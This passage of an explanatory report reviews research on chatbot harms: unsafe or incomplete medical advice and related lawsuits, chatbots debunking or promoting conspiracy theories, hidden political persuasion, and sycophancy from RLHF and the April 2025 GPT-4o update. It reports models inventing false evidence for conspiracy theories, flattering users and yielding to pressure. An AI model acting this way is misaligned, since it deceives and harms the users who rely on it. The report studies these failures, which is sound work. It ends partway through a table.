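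Newer models also differ from one another. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. The rates were higher for high-risk cases, at 8%, 16% and 22%. Each model gave only 50 high-risk responses, so the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini in those cases is just four answers. All three high-risk rates are still far below 52%.

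### Advice that leaves something out

A chatbot can also give advice that is correct but dangerously incomplete. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that counts harmful recommendations and missing ones. It has 100 basic cases in ten medical specialties. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot makes a severe error if it fails to recommend an action that all three rated 9 or recommends one that all three rated 1.

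In tests of 20 recent LLMs and four AI tools for doctors, responses could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The tools for doctors, which search medical literature and guidelines before answering, had the lowest error rates.

Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than even the worst system. That is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise go without care, but someone who could see a specialist next week needs to know how the chatbot compares with the specialist.

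The test cases come from messages that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, which the researchers altered to protect patients' privacy. A doctor had already examined the patient, picked out the important facts and worked out what to ask. The test therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a worried person types two lines about a headache.

The scoring was also strict. A separate AI system compared each answer with the list of actions, and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which doctors might not have thought to include either. This strictness probably makes the error rates too high, though it should affect the comparison between systems less.

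Having a doctor read the advice helps, but doctors also ignore some good suggestions. In a randomized trial of 101 American physicians, those with access to GPT-5.4 or other AI tools wrote better treatment plans than those without. They still left out many appropriate recommendations that the model had made, and scored lower than the best models alone. Medical training does not fully prevent the loss of good advice that Bean and colleagues found among the public.

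### Vaccines, cancer and other common questions

Bixonimania, the invented eye condition, is a data void, but the web has plenty of reliable pages about vaccines and cancer. It also has many false ones, and a model learns from both.

Tests of chatbots on such subjects have given very different results. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports on a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked the US government's chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and it got some right and some wrong.

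Chatbots have given better answers to ordinary questions about cancer treatment. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found that Copilot and Gemini were highly accurate about oral cancer drugs, including recently approved ones, but their answers were hard to read and only moderately complete. A patient might learn what a drug does but miss a warning about taking it. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and gemini responses to patient-oriented questions*, ChatGPT and Gemini both did well on questions about breast cancer and its surgery, and ChatGPT scored higher.

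The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. The researchers who studied cancer drugs based their questions on standard fact sheets, so the questions had clear answers and contained no false claims. Someone who has just read that a vaccine causes autism may ask a leading question, and leading questions also caused trouble in the tests of political claims. Researchers also disagree about how bad an answer must be to count as a failure.

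Chatbots have sometimes given more accurate and safer health information than experts. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, which is about weight-loss operations, reviewers marked 5% of chatbot answers and 17% of experts' answers as incorrect. About 3% of the chatbot answers were potentially harmful or misleading, compared with 10% of the experts'. The models were old, but ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 gave no incorrect answers. The study tested written information about a well-documented subject, so it does not show that a chatbot can decide who should have surgery.

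Real patients' questions are a better guide to everyday risk. In a study cited in *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), Rachel Draelos and colleagues had physicians assess chatbot replies to 222 such questions. Between 5% and 13% of the replies were unsafe, depending on the model. The four models tested were versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama that are no longer current.

*The risks of AI-generated health advice*, a 2026 editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, gives examples of unsafe answers from the same four families of chatbot. One reply recommended water for infants, which can be dangerous for young babies. Others left out emergency precautions after a miscarriage, or suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. The last two are omissions, which were also the most common kind of error in the test by Wu and colleagues.

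### People who followed the advice

Bad health advice does harm only if someone acts on it, and many people do. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports an online survey of 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 48% had followed the advice and 19% had checked it elsewhere. People were more likely to follow advice from search engines, health websites and social media than advice from chatbots, but they were also more likely to check it. These percentages are rough because the survey included so few chatbot users.

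In the best-known medical case, a 60-year-old man worried about the health effects of table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He then replaced salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that he arrived at an emergency department three months later with paranoia and hallucinations. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early 20th century, when bromide was a widely used sedative.

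His doctors described the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025). BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes that they could not verify what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked ChatGPT themselves what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer may have been correct as chemistry and dangerous only as dietary advice. ChatGPT might have prevented the harm by asking him why he wanted to know.

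One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show why a test of factual accuracy could miss the danger. A statement about bromide that is harmless to someone cleaning can harm someone who applies it to cooking. OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which say that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition and that users should not rely on its output as their only source of information.

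Several lawsuits filed in California in 2026 make more serious allegations, and the courts have yet to test them:

- **Sam Nelson**, a 19-year-old student, died in May 2025 after combining Xanax, alcohol and kratom, a herbal product with effects like those of opioids. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by the kratom, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026).
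- **Scott Winters**, a former pastor from Florida, survived a blood clot in the lung. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports his allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment for the symptoms that came before it.
- **Bowen Wan**, who had epilepsy, died in 2026 after reducing her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams to zero, according to the complaint described in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule for coming off it.

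Winters and Wan's parents argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports in Wan's case. Another suit, over advice about a man's mental health treatment, makes a similar claim. OpenAI says that its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. The licensing argument is stronger where ChatGPT allegedly gave instructions for one patient, such as a dosing schedule, than where it gave general facts about a drug.

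Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death* reports that Nelson's parents have also asked the court to pause ChatGPT Health. Their son died more than seven months before the feature existed, so his conversations cannot show how it behaves. They may show how an earlier version of ChatGPT behaved over a long period, which the main triage tests did not examine. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a statement from the family's lawyers, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged increasingly dangerous behaviour over several months.

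The families will also have to prove that the advice caused the harm. A person who wanted to stop taking a drug might have done so without a chatbot. A court will need to know what the user asked, what warnings ChatGPT gave and whether a doctor was involved. With complete chat records, it could answer some of these questions, something the doctors in the bromide case could not do.

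## Conspiracy theories and political persuasion

A conspiracy theory attributes an event to the secret actions of a powerful group. Some conspiracies are real, but most of the theories studied in chatbot research are false, such as the claim that the American government carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. A chatbot might confirm such a theory to someone who is curious about it, or talk them out of it. In experiments, conversations of five to ten minutes changed people's views substantially in either direction. An eight-week trial closer to ordinary use found a much smaller effect on political views.

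### What chatbots say when asked

In November 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Just Asking Questions*, put scripted questions to seven chatbots, counting two versions of ChatGPT and two modes of Grok. They wrote every question in the voice of one "casually curious" person, who has heard a claim and wants to know more. Five of the theories were well known:

- The US government had a hand in the 9/11 attacks.
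- Someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald was behind the assassination of President Kennedy.
- Aircraft spread harmful "chemtrails".
- Barack Obama was born in Kenya.
- A "Great Replacement" plot aims to replace white populations.

The other four, from that year's news, were that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating pets, that Donald Trump had staged an attempt on his own life, and that he had rigged the 2024 election.

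The chatbots usually countered a theory with facts. They did this most consistently for 9/11, chemtrails, Obama's birthplace and the hurricane, and less consistently for the two theories about Trump. They expressed disapproval most openly for the theories about the Great Replacement and Haitian immigrants. The exception was Kennedy's assassination, where all the chatbots described the theories at length and largely avoided taking a position. FitzGerald and colleagues consider this a weakness, because people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others. But they acknowledge that real questions about the assassination remain open, so some of the hedging may have been accurate.

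Perplexity gave facts and pointed to reliable sources most consistently. Google's Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly about politics. Grok often presented a theory and the evidence against it as two equal sides, especially in its "Fun Mode", which xAI has since removed from the menu. When a question assumed that 9/11 was an inside job, Grok responded that it had debunked the idea, then recommended websites that promote it.

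Leading questions did not make the answers worse. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones. The study included no follow-up questions, and all the models tested are now out of date. Leading questions have been more of a problem in audits of recent political claims, perhaps because chatbots recognise a famous theory more easily than a recent rumour.

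*CONSPIRED* (Bates, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) later tested a less obvious request, asking six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to make a text sound more journalistic. The models complied without objection for 40.3% of excerpts from conspiracy articles, but for only 19.7% of false claims on similar subjects that fact-checkers had refuted. GPT-4o refused only three of the 50 excerpts. The models may have accepted the excerpts more often because many of them insinuate a motive or dismiss official accounts without making a checkable claim. Editing a text is not the same as endorsing it, but it would make the propaganda more polished.

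### Talking people out of a theory

Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs as meeting a psychological need, which would make them hard to change with evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested another possibility, that earlier corrections had been too weak and too general. Each participant described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated.

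Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A person who started with a belief rating of 80 would typically end at about 64, so many participants became less certain without giving up the theory. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true and the rest as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

*Science*, which had published the study, attached a warning to it in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The main analyses of these data include 2,044 people and again show a reduction of about 20%.

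The finding also has support from other experiments. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced it twice, as Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite a review of nine trials with an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and allows comparisons between studies that use different scales.)

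The chatbot's replies seem to persuade people mainly through the facts they contain. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes. The ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, also attributes the effect mainly to factual content. People do not seem to be deferring to a machine, since Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method works even if people think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that it works for theories about health despite people knowing that the chatbot is an AI.

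### Talking people into one

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to test whether a chatbot is less persuasive when it argues for something false, as might be expected if facts are what persuade people. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only those who rated their belief between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. An AI fact-checker classed 91% of the theories as false.

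In most versions of the experiment, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief on the 100-point scale and, when the chatbot was promoting a theory, the share of its supporting claims that the fact-checker rated false.

| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
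| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it, and its normal safeguards made no clear difference. One participant's belief rating for the claim that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after standard GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence.

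Debunking still had the advantage of producing more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. But people in that experiment rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to it. This may be because people who half believe a theory find it more pleasant to hear that they are right.

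The more recent models changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o did, but models that made more false claims were not clearly more persuasive. Gemini made false claims about twice as often as Claude but raised belief in the theory less, partly because it tried to promote the theory in 88% of conversations, compared with 97% for Claude.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory it was told to promote in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. So a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories on request, though in early 2026 three of the four leading models in the experiment still did. All four have since had successors.

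An instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments also helped, cutting GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds while leaving its debunking about as strong as before. In about 15% of conversations the model did not argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. It could still choose suggestive facts and leave out their context, which a program that checks one claim at a time would miss. The instruction also depends on whoever writes the system prompt, and a propagandist would leave it out.

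The false beliefs were easy to reverse in the study. After the chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99 ended at 10. But this correction came within minutes and addressed the exact claims the person had just heard. Someone misled outside the study would probably get a vaguer correction much later, or no correction at all.

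### What people would share

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to publish it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2 points.

Promotion had much less effect on these posts than on private belief. The share who would publish a supporting post rose by about 9 points after a conversation with Claude or Grok and 4 points after one with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about a doubtful claim when their reputation is at stake. That would slow the spread of a falsehood from one misled user to others. But nobody published anything in the study, and people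 unsure of a theory may be more cautious than committed believers.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on the persuasiveness of 19 language models, with almost 77,000 participants and 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Model size and tailoring the message to the individual mattered less. Long conversations full of facts and evidence were the most persuasive.

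The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This may be because a model pushed to produce as many facts as possible runs short of true ones, rather than because falsehoods persuade better than facts. The conspiracy experiments fit this explanation, since requiring models to be truthful weakened their arguments for false theories but had little effect on their arguments against them.

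For a 2025 *Nature* paper on real election campaigns, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences more than campaign videos usually do, and the models relied mainly on facts and evidence. In all three countries, models that argued for the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims.

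Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A campaign may therefore gain more from AI's low cost than from using personal data to write a different message for every voter, which is a common fear about AI.

### Following a wrong fact-check

People also change their minds when a chatbot meant to inform them gives them wrong information. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) asked 705 Americans to rate their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, check each one with a chatbot, and rate it again. The chatbot was GPT-5.1 with web search, set up to take either a left-wing or a right-wing view. In the first experiment people used both versions, and in the second they chose one.

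| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced trust about as much as a correct one increased it. Wrong verdicts did less damage on false headlines, perhaps because people doubted the story themselves. The chatbot's political leaning made little difference, even when it was the opposite of the user's.

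Following the chatbot was reasonable, because it gave the right verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on its leaning and whether the headline was true. But users could not easily tell which verdicts were wrong. These chatbots also had instructions to consult fact-checking sites where possible, and a general-purpose chatbot may do worse. In a 2024 study cited by He and colleagues, ChatGPT without web search labelled only 15% of true headlines as true.

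Hearing AI advisers argue both sides of a claim seems to help people judge it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 with advice from GPT-4o. In the 140 sessions where a person began with the right answer and a single AI adviser argued for the wrong one, the person kept the right answer only 49% of the time. When two advisers argued opposite sides, overall accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. The single adviser was instructed to argue its side, so it was probably more insistent than a chatbot that gives a wrong answer by mistake.

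### From paid experiments to elections

In nearly all these experiments, paid participants discuss a chosen subject and report their views within minutes. The results show how persuasive a chatbot is once it has started a conversation meant to persuade. Its effect on an election also depends on how often such conversations happen and how long the change in people's views lasts.

Velez and colleagues tried to measure this directly with a chatbot they built. 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota first used it for a month to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, until late September 2026, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Universal basic income is a regular government payment to everyone. The other participants used an ordinary version,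 and at the end some of them had one conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a ballot on the policy, hidden persuasion would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The range for the 1-point estimate is −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to decide a close race.

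One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Passing mentions were also much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Among people who received at least one of the hidden arguments because of the instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

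The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while a hidden argument might have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for a hidden argument within a day of the final survey, the effect of hidden arguments was 0.099, nearly three times the overall figure but less than a third of the open conversation's. Velez and colleagues found this after the fact, in a group defined by how people used the chatbot, so it is weak evidence that recent arguments have a larger effect.

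A determined company could push harder than this deliberately restrained chatbot did, or train a model specifically to persuade, but it would risk discovery. Even in this trial, users whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were somewhat more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a chatbot correcting economic misconceptions persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased.

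Other features of the trial probably made persuasion easier than it would be in an election. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, whereas most voters already know which party they prefer. Participants also received money for at least ten conversations a week. The hopeful results on conspiracy theories have the same problem, because a committed believer at home has little reason to spend ten minutes with a chatbot that disagrees, and can easily look for one that agrees. When He and colleagues let people choose a fact-checker, 89% of liberals picked the left-wing one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-wing one.

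The evidence on how long the effects last is mixed. Debunking a conspiracy theory still had an effect after two months. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, but the effect had shrunk by about 40%, to 0.101, three weeks later. If effects on opinions about candidates fade at a similar rate, a conversation in spring may have little effect on a vote in November.

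Conversations close to the vote would then matter more, and they are also more common. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026. The share was more than 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's later review of the midterms. The trial ended five weeks before the midterms, so it did not cover the final days, when a biased chatbot would have had the most chances to influence voters and its effect would have had the least time to fade.

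## Chatbots that flatter users and feed delusions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this is inaccurate or against the users' interests. It can be as minor as praising a weak poem, or as serious as telling a paranoid person that the neighbours really are watching. Much of it comes from post-training, and developers have struggled to remove it, partly because users like it.

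### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds, and RLHF raters compare an answer that corrects the mistake with one that warmly agrees. If they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the preference model learns to score it about 0.2 points higher than the correction.

The training that follows raises the LLM's scores but keeps it fairly close to its earlier behaviour. In Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the ideal result of this step is

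new probability of an answer ∝ old probability · e^(β · r)

where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes. If every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points more than every correction, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 55/45, or about 1.22. For a model that agreed with the mistake 20% of the time before this training, the results are:

| Training pressure (β) | Share of answers that agree with the mistake |
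|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

Although the raters were almost evenly split, the model nearly always agrees under strong pressure. The same process can also remove sycophancy. If raters had preferred the correction by 55% to 45%, agreement would have fallen to about 3% at β = 10. The result also depends on how often the model agreed at the start. A model that began by agreeing 1% of the time would reach only 7% at that pressure.

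Strong objections count for more than mild preferences because the score gap depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices. Suppose raters favour agreement by 55% to 45% in nine out of ten comparisons, but reject it 99% of the time in the tenth, where the falsehood is obvious. The average is then negative, so training reduces agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available preference models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the top-scoring reply from increasingly large samples, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

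### Do people really prefer agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early study at Anthropic, suggested that people slightly prefer answers that match the user's views. It analysed 15,000 comparisons and found that this match was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though no single feature shifted the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The models were already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning from human feedback began, so that training cannot be the only cause.

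*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from Meta, found only a slight preference for more agreeable answers in three large sets of human comparisons. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on answers, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries.

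Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. On false claims about morals and relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2 points. Raters therefore do not always prefer flattery. But a model rewarded mostly for agreeing with users who are right may still learn to agree in general, and the table above shows that a small bias is enough to cause this.

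AI judges, which many developers now use alongside human raters, can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for 20 desirable qualities. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on such rules agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of its answers, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite qualities. The researchers picked the qualities most likely to cause trouble, so the average effect in practice may be smaller still.

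### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The company then had about 500 million weekly users, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effects of the changes.

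None of the formal tests caught the problem. The model did well in automated tests of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. Safety tests that could block a release concentrated on malicious users, and no pre-release test measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable results and released it.

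By Sunday 27 April the company had seen enough complaints and internal data to change course. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. A trial with users could not have settled whether the model was sycophantic, because users rate sycophantic models highly.

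### What flattering advice does to people

The most thorough experiments on users come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models affirmed what the poster did in 51% of cases, although the community had judged every poster to be in the wrong. The models also affirmed 47% of statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature.

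The study is often cited for finding that AI affirms users "49% more often" than people do. This figure seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the Reddit posts were selected so that the human rate was zero.

In the main experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had set the chatbot either to endorse the person's actions, about as often as leading commercial models did, or to disapprove of them. Afterwards, people who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points (10%) lower.

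Effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. These judgments did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, or on whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. People rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the flattering model again.

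The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. The researchers also couldn't know who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. They measured intentions straight after the chat and did not follow up on whether anyone apologised. Still, a company that judges its chatbot by ratings and return visits has a reason to keep the version that made people less willing to apologise.

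### Current models under pressure

Several leading models of 2026 still give in when a user insists. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a confident but mistaken user who invented a new objection after every reply, for up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions that each contained a false premise, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and 100 that each assumed a stereotype. A model failed if it stated the falsehood or stereotype as true in its own voice.

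| Model | False premise, within 5 turns | False premise, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-premise figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model lacked the right answer from the start. Claude was also the judge, which may have skewed the results in its favour, though a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the final rates are a poor guide to everyday chats. They are more relevant to people with a fixed belief, who may well argue for that long.

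Appeals to emotion worked best, weakening the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the failures they analysed, so more knowledge would not have prevented those failures. In the traffic-light example, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply left the note out.

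### How a long conversation can reinforce a belief

Someone who believes that a radio presenter is sending them private messages might tell a chatbot, which might reply that this is a fascinating pattern. That reply becomes part of the input for the chatbot's next one. When the person asks what the messages mean, the most likely continuation is an answer that assumes the messages exist. After fifty such exchanges, nearly all of the model's input treats them as real.

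Role-play makes this worse. A model playing a spirit or a secretly conscious machine tends to stay in character, and a user who has stopped seeing it as a game may take its lines as confirmation. Memory, which carries details from one chat to the next, means that a new conversation no longer starts fresh. A saved note that the user "is decoding radio messages" brings the belief back as background information.

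Experiments support parts of this account. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of an invented user before a message designed to draw undeserved agreement. The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while another person's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 34% of replies to users who seemed closed to correction, as a person with a delusion probably would, compared with 14% of replies to users who seemed open to it.

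Length alone did not increase agreement. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced it, while chats with personal content raised it by about 2 points. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

### What clinicians have seen

"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a diagnosis. Psychosis means losing touch with reality, for instance through hallucinations or delusions (false beliefs that persist despite evidence against them). The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to them. In August 2025, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said he had seen 12 patients hospitalized that year with psychosis involving AI.

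Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published one of the most detailed cases. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis became convinced that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis. The chat records show that the chatbot encouraged the belief, but not whether she would have become ill without it.

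It is also often unclear whether the heavy chatbot use or the illness came first. Someone entering a manic episode typically sleeps little, talks a great deal and has grand ideas, and a chatbot is available all night to discuss them. Heavy use may then be an early symptom, a cause, or both. Complete chat logs help more than a patient's memory to establish the order. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is an early study of such logs. But people whose conversations went badly are the most likely to come to a doctor's or researcher's attention. Researchers would need to follow a large group of users and similar non-users over time to learn how common the problem is.

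### How many users are in distress

The only large-scale figures come from the company itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users each week whose messages show certain signs. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) gives the total at the time as more than 800 million, which allows a conversion to people:

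| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
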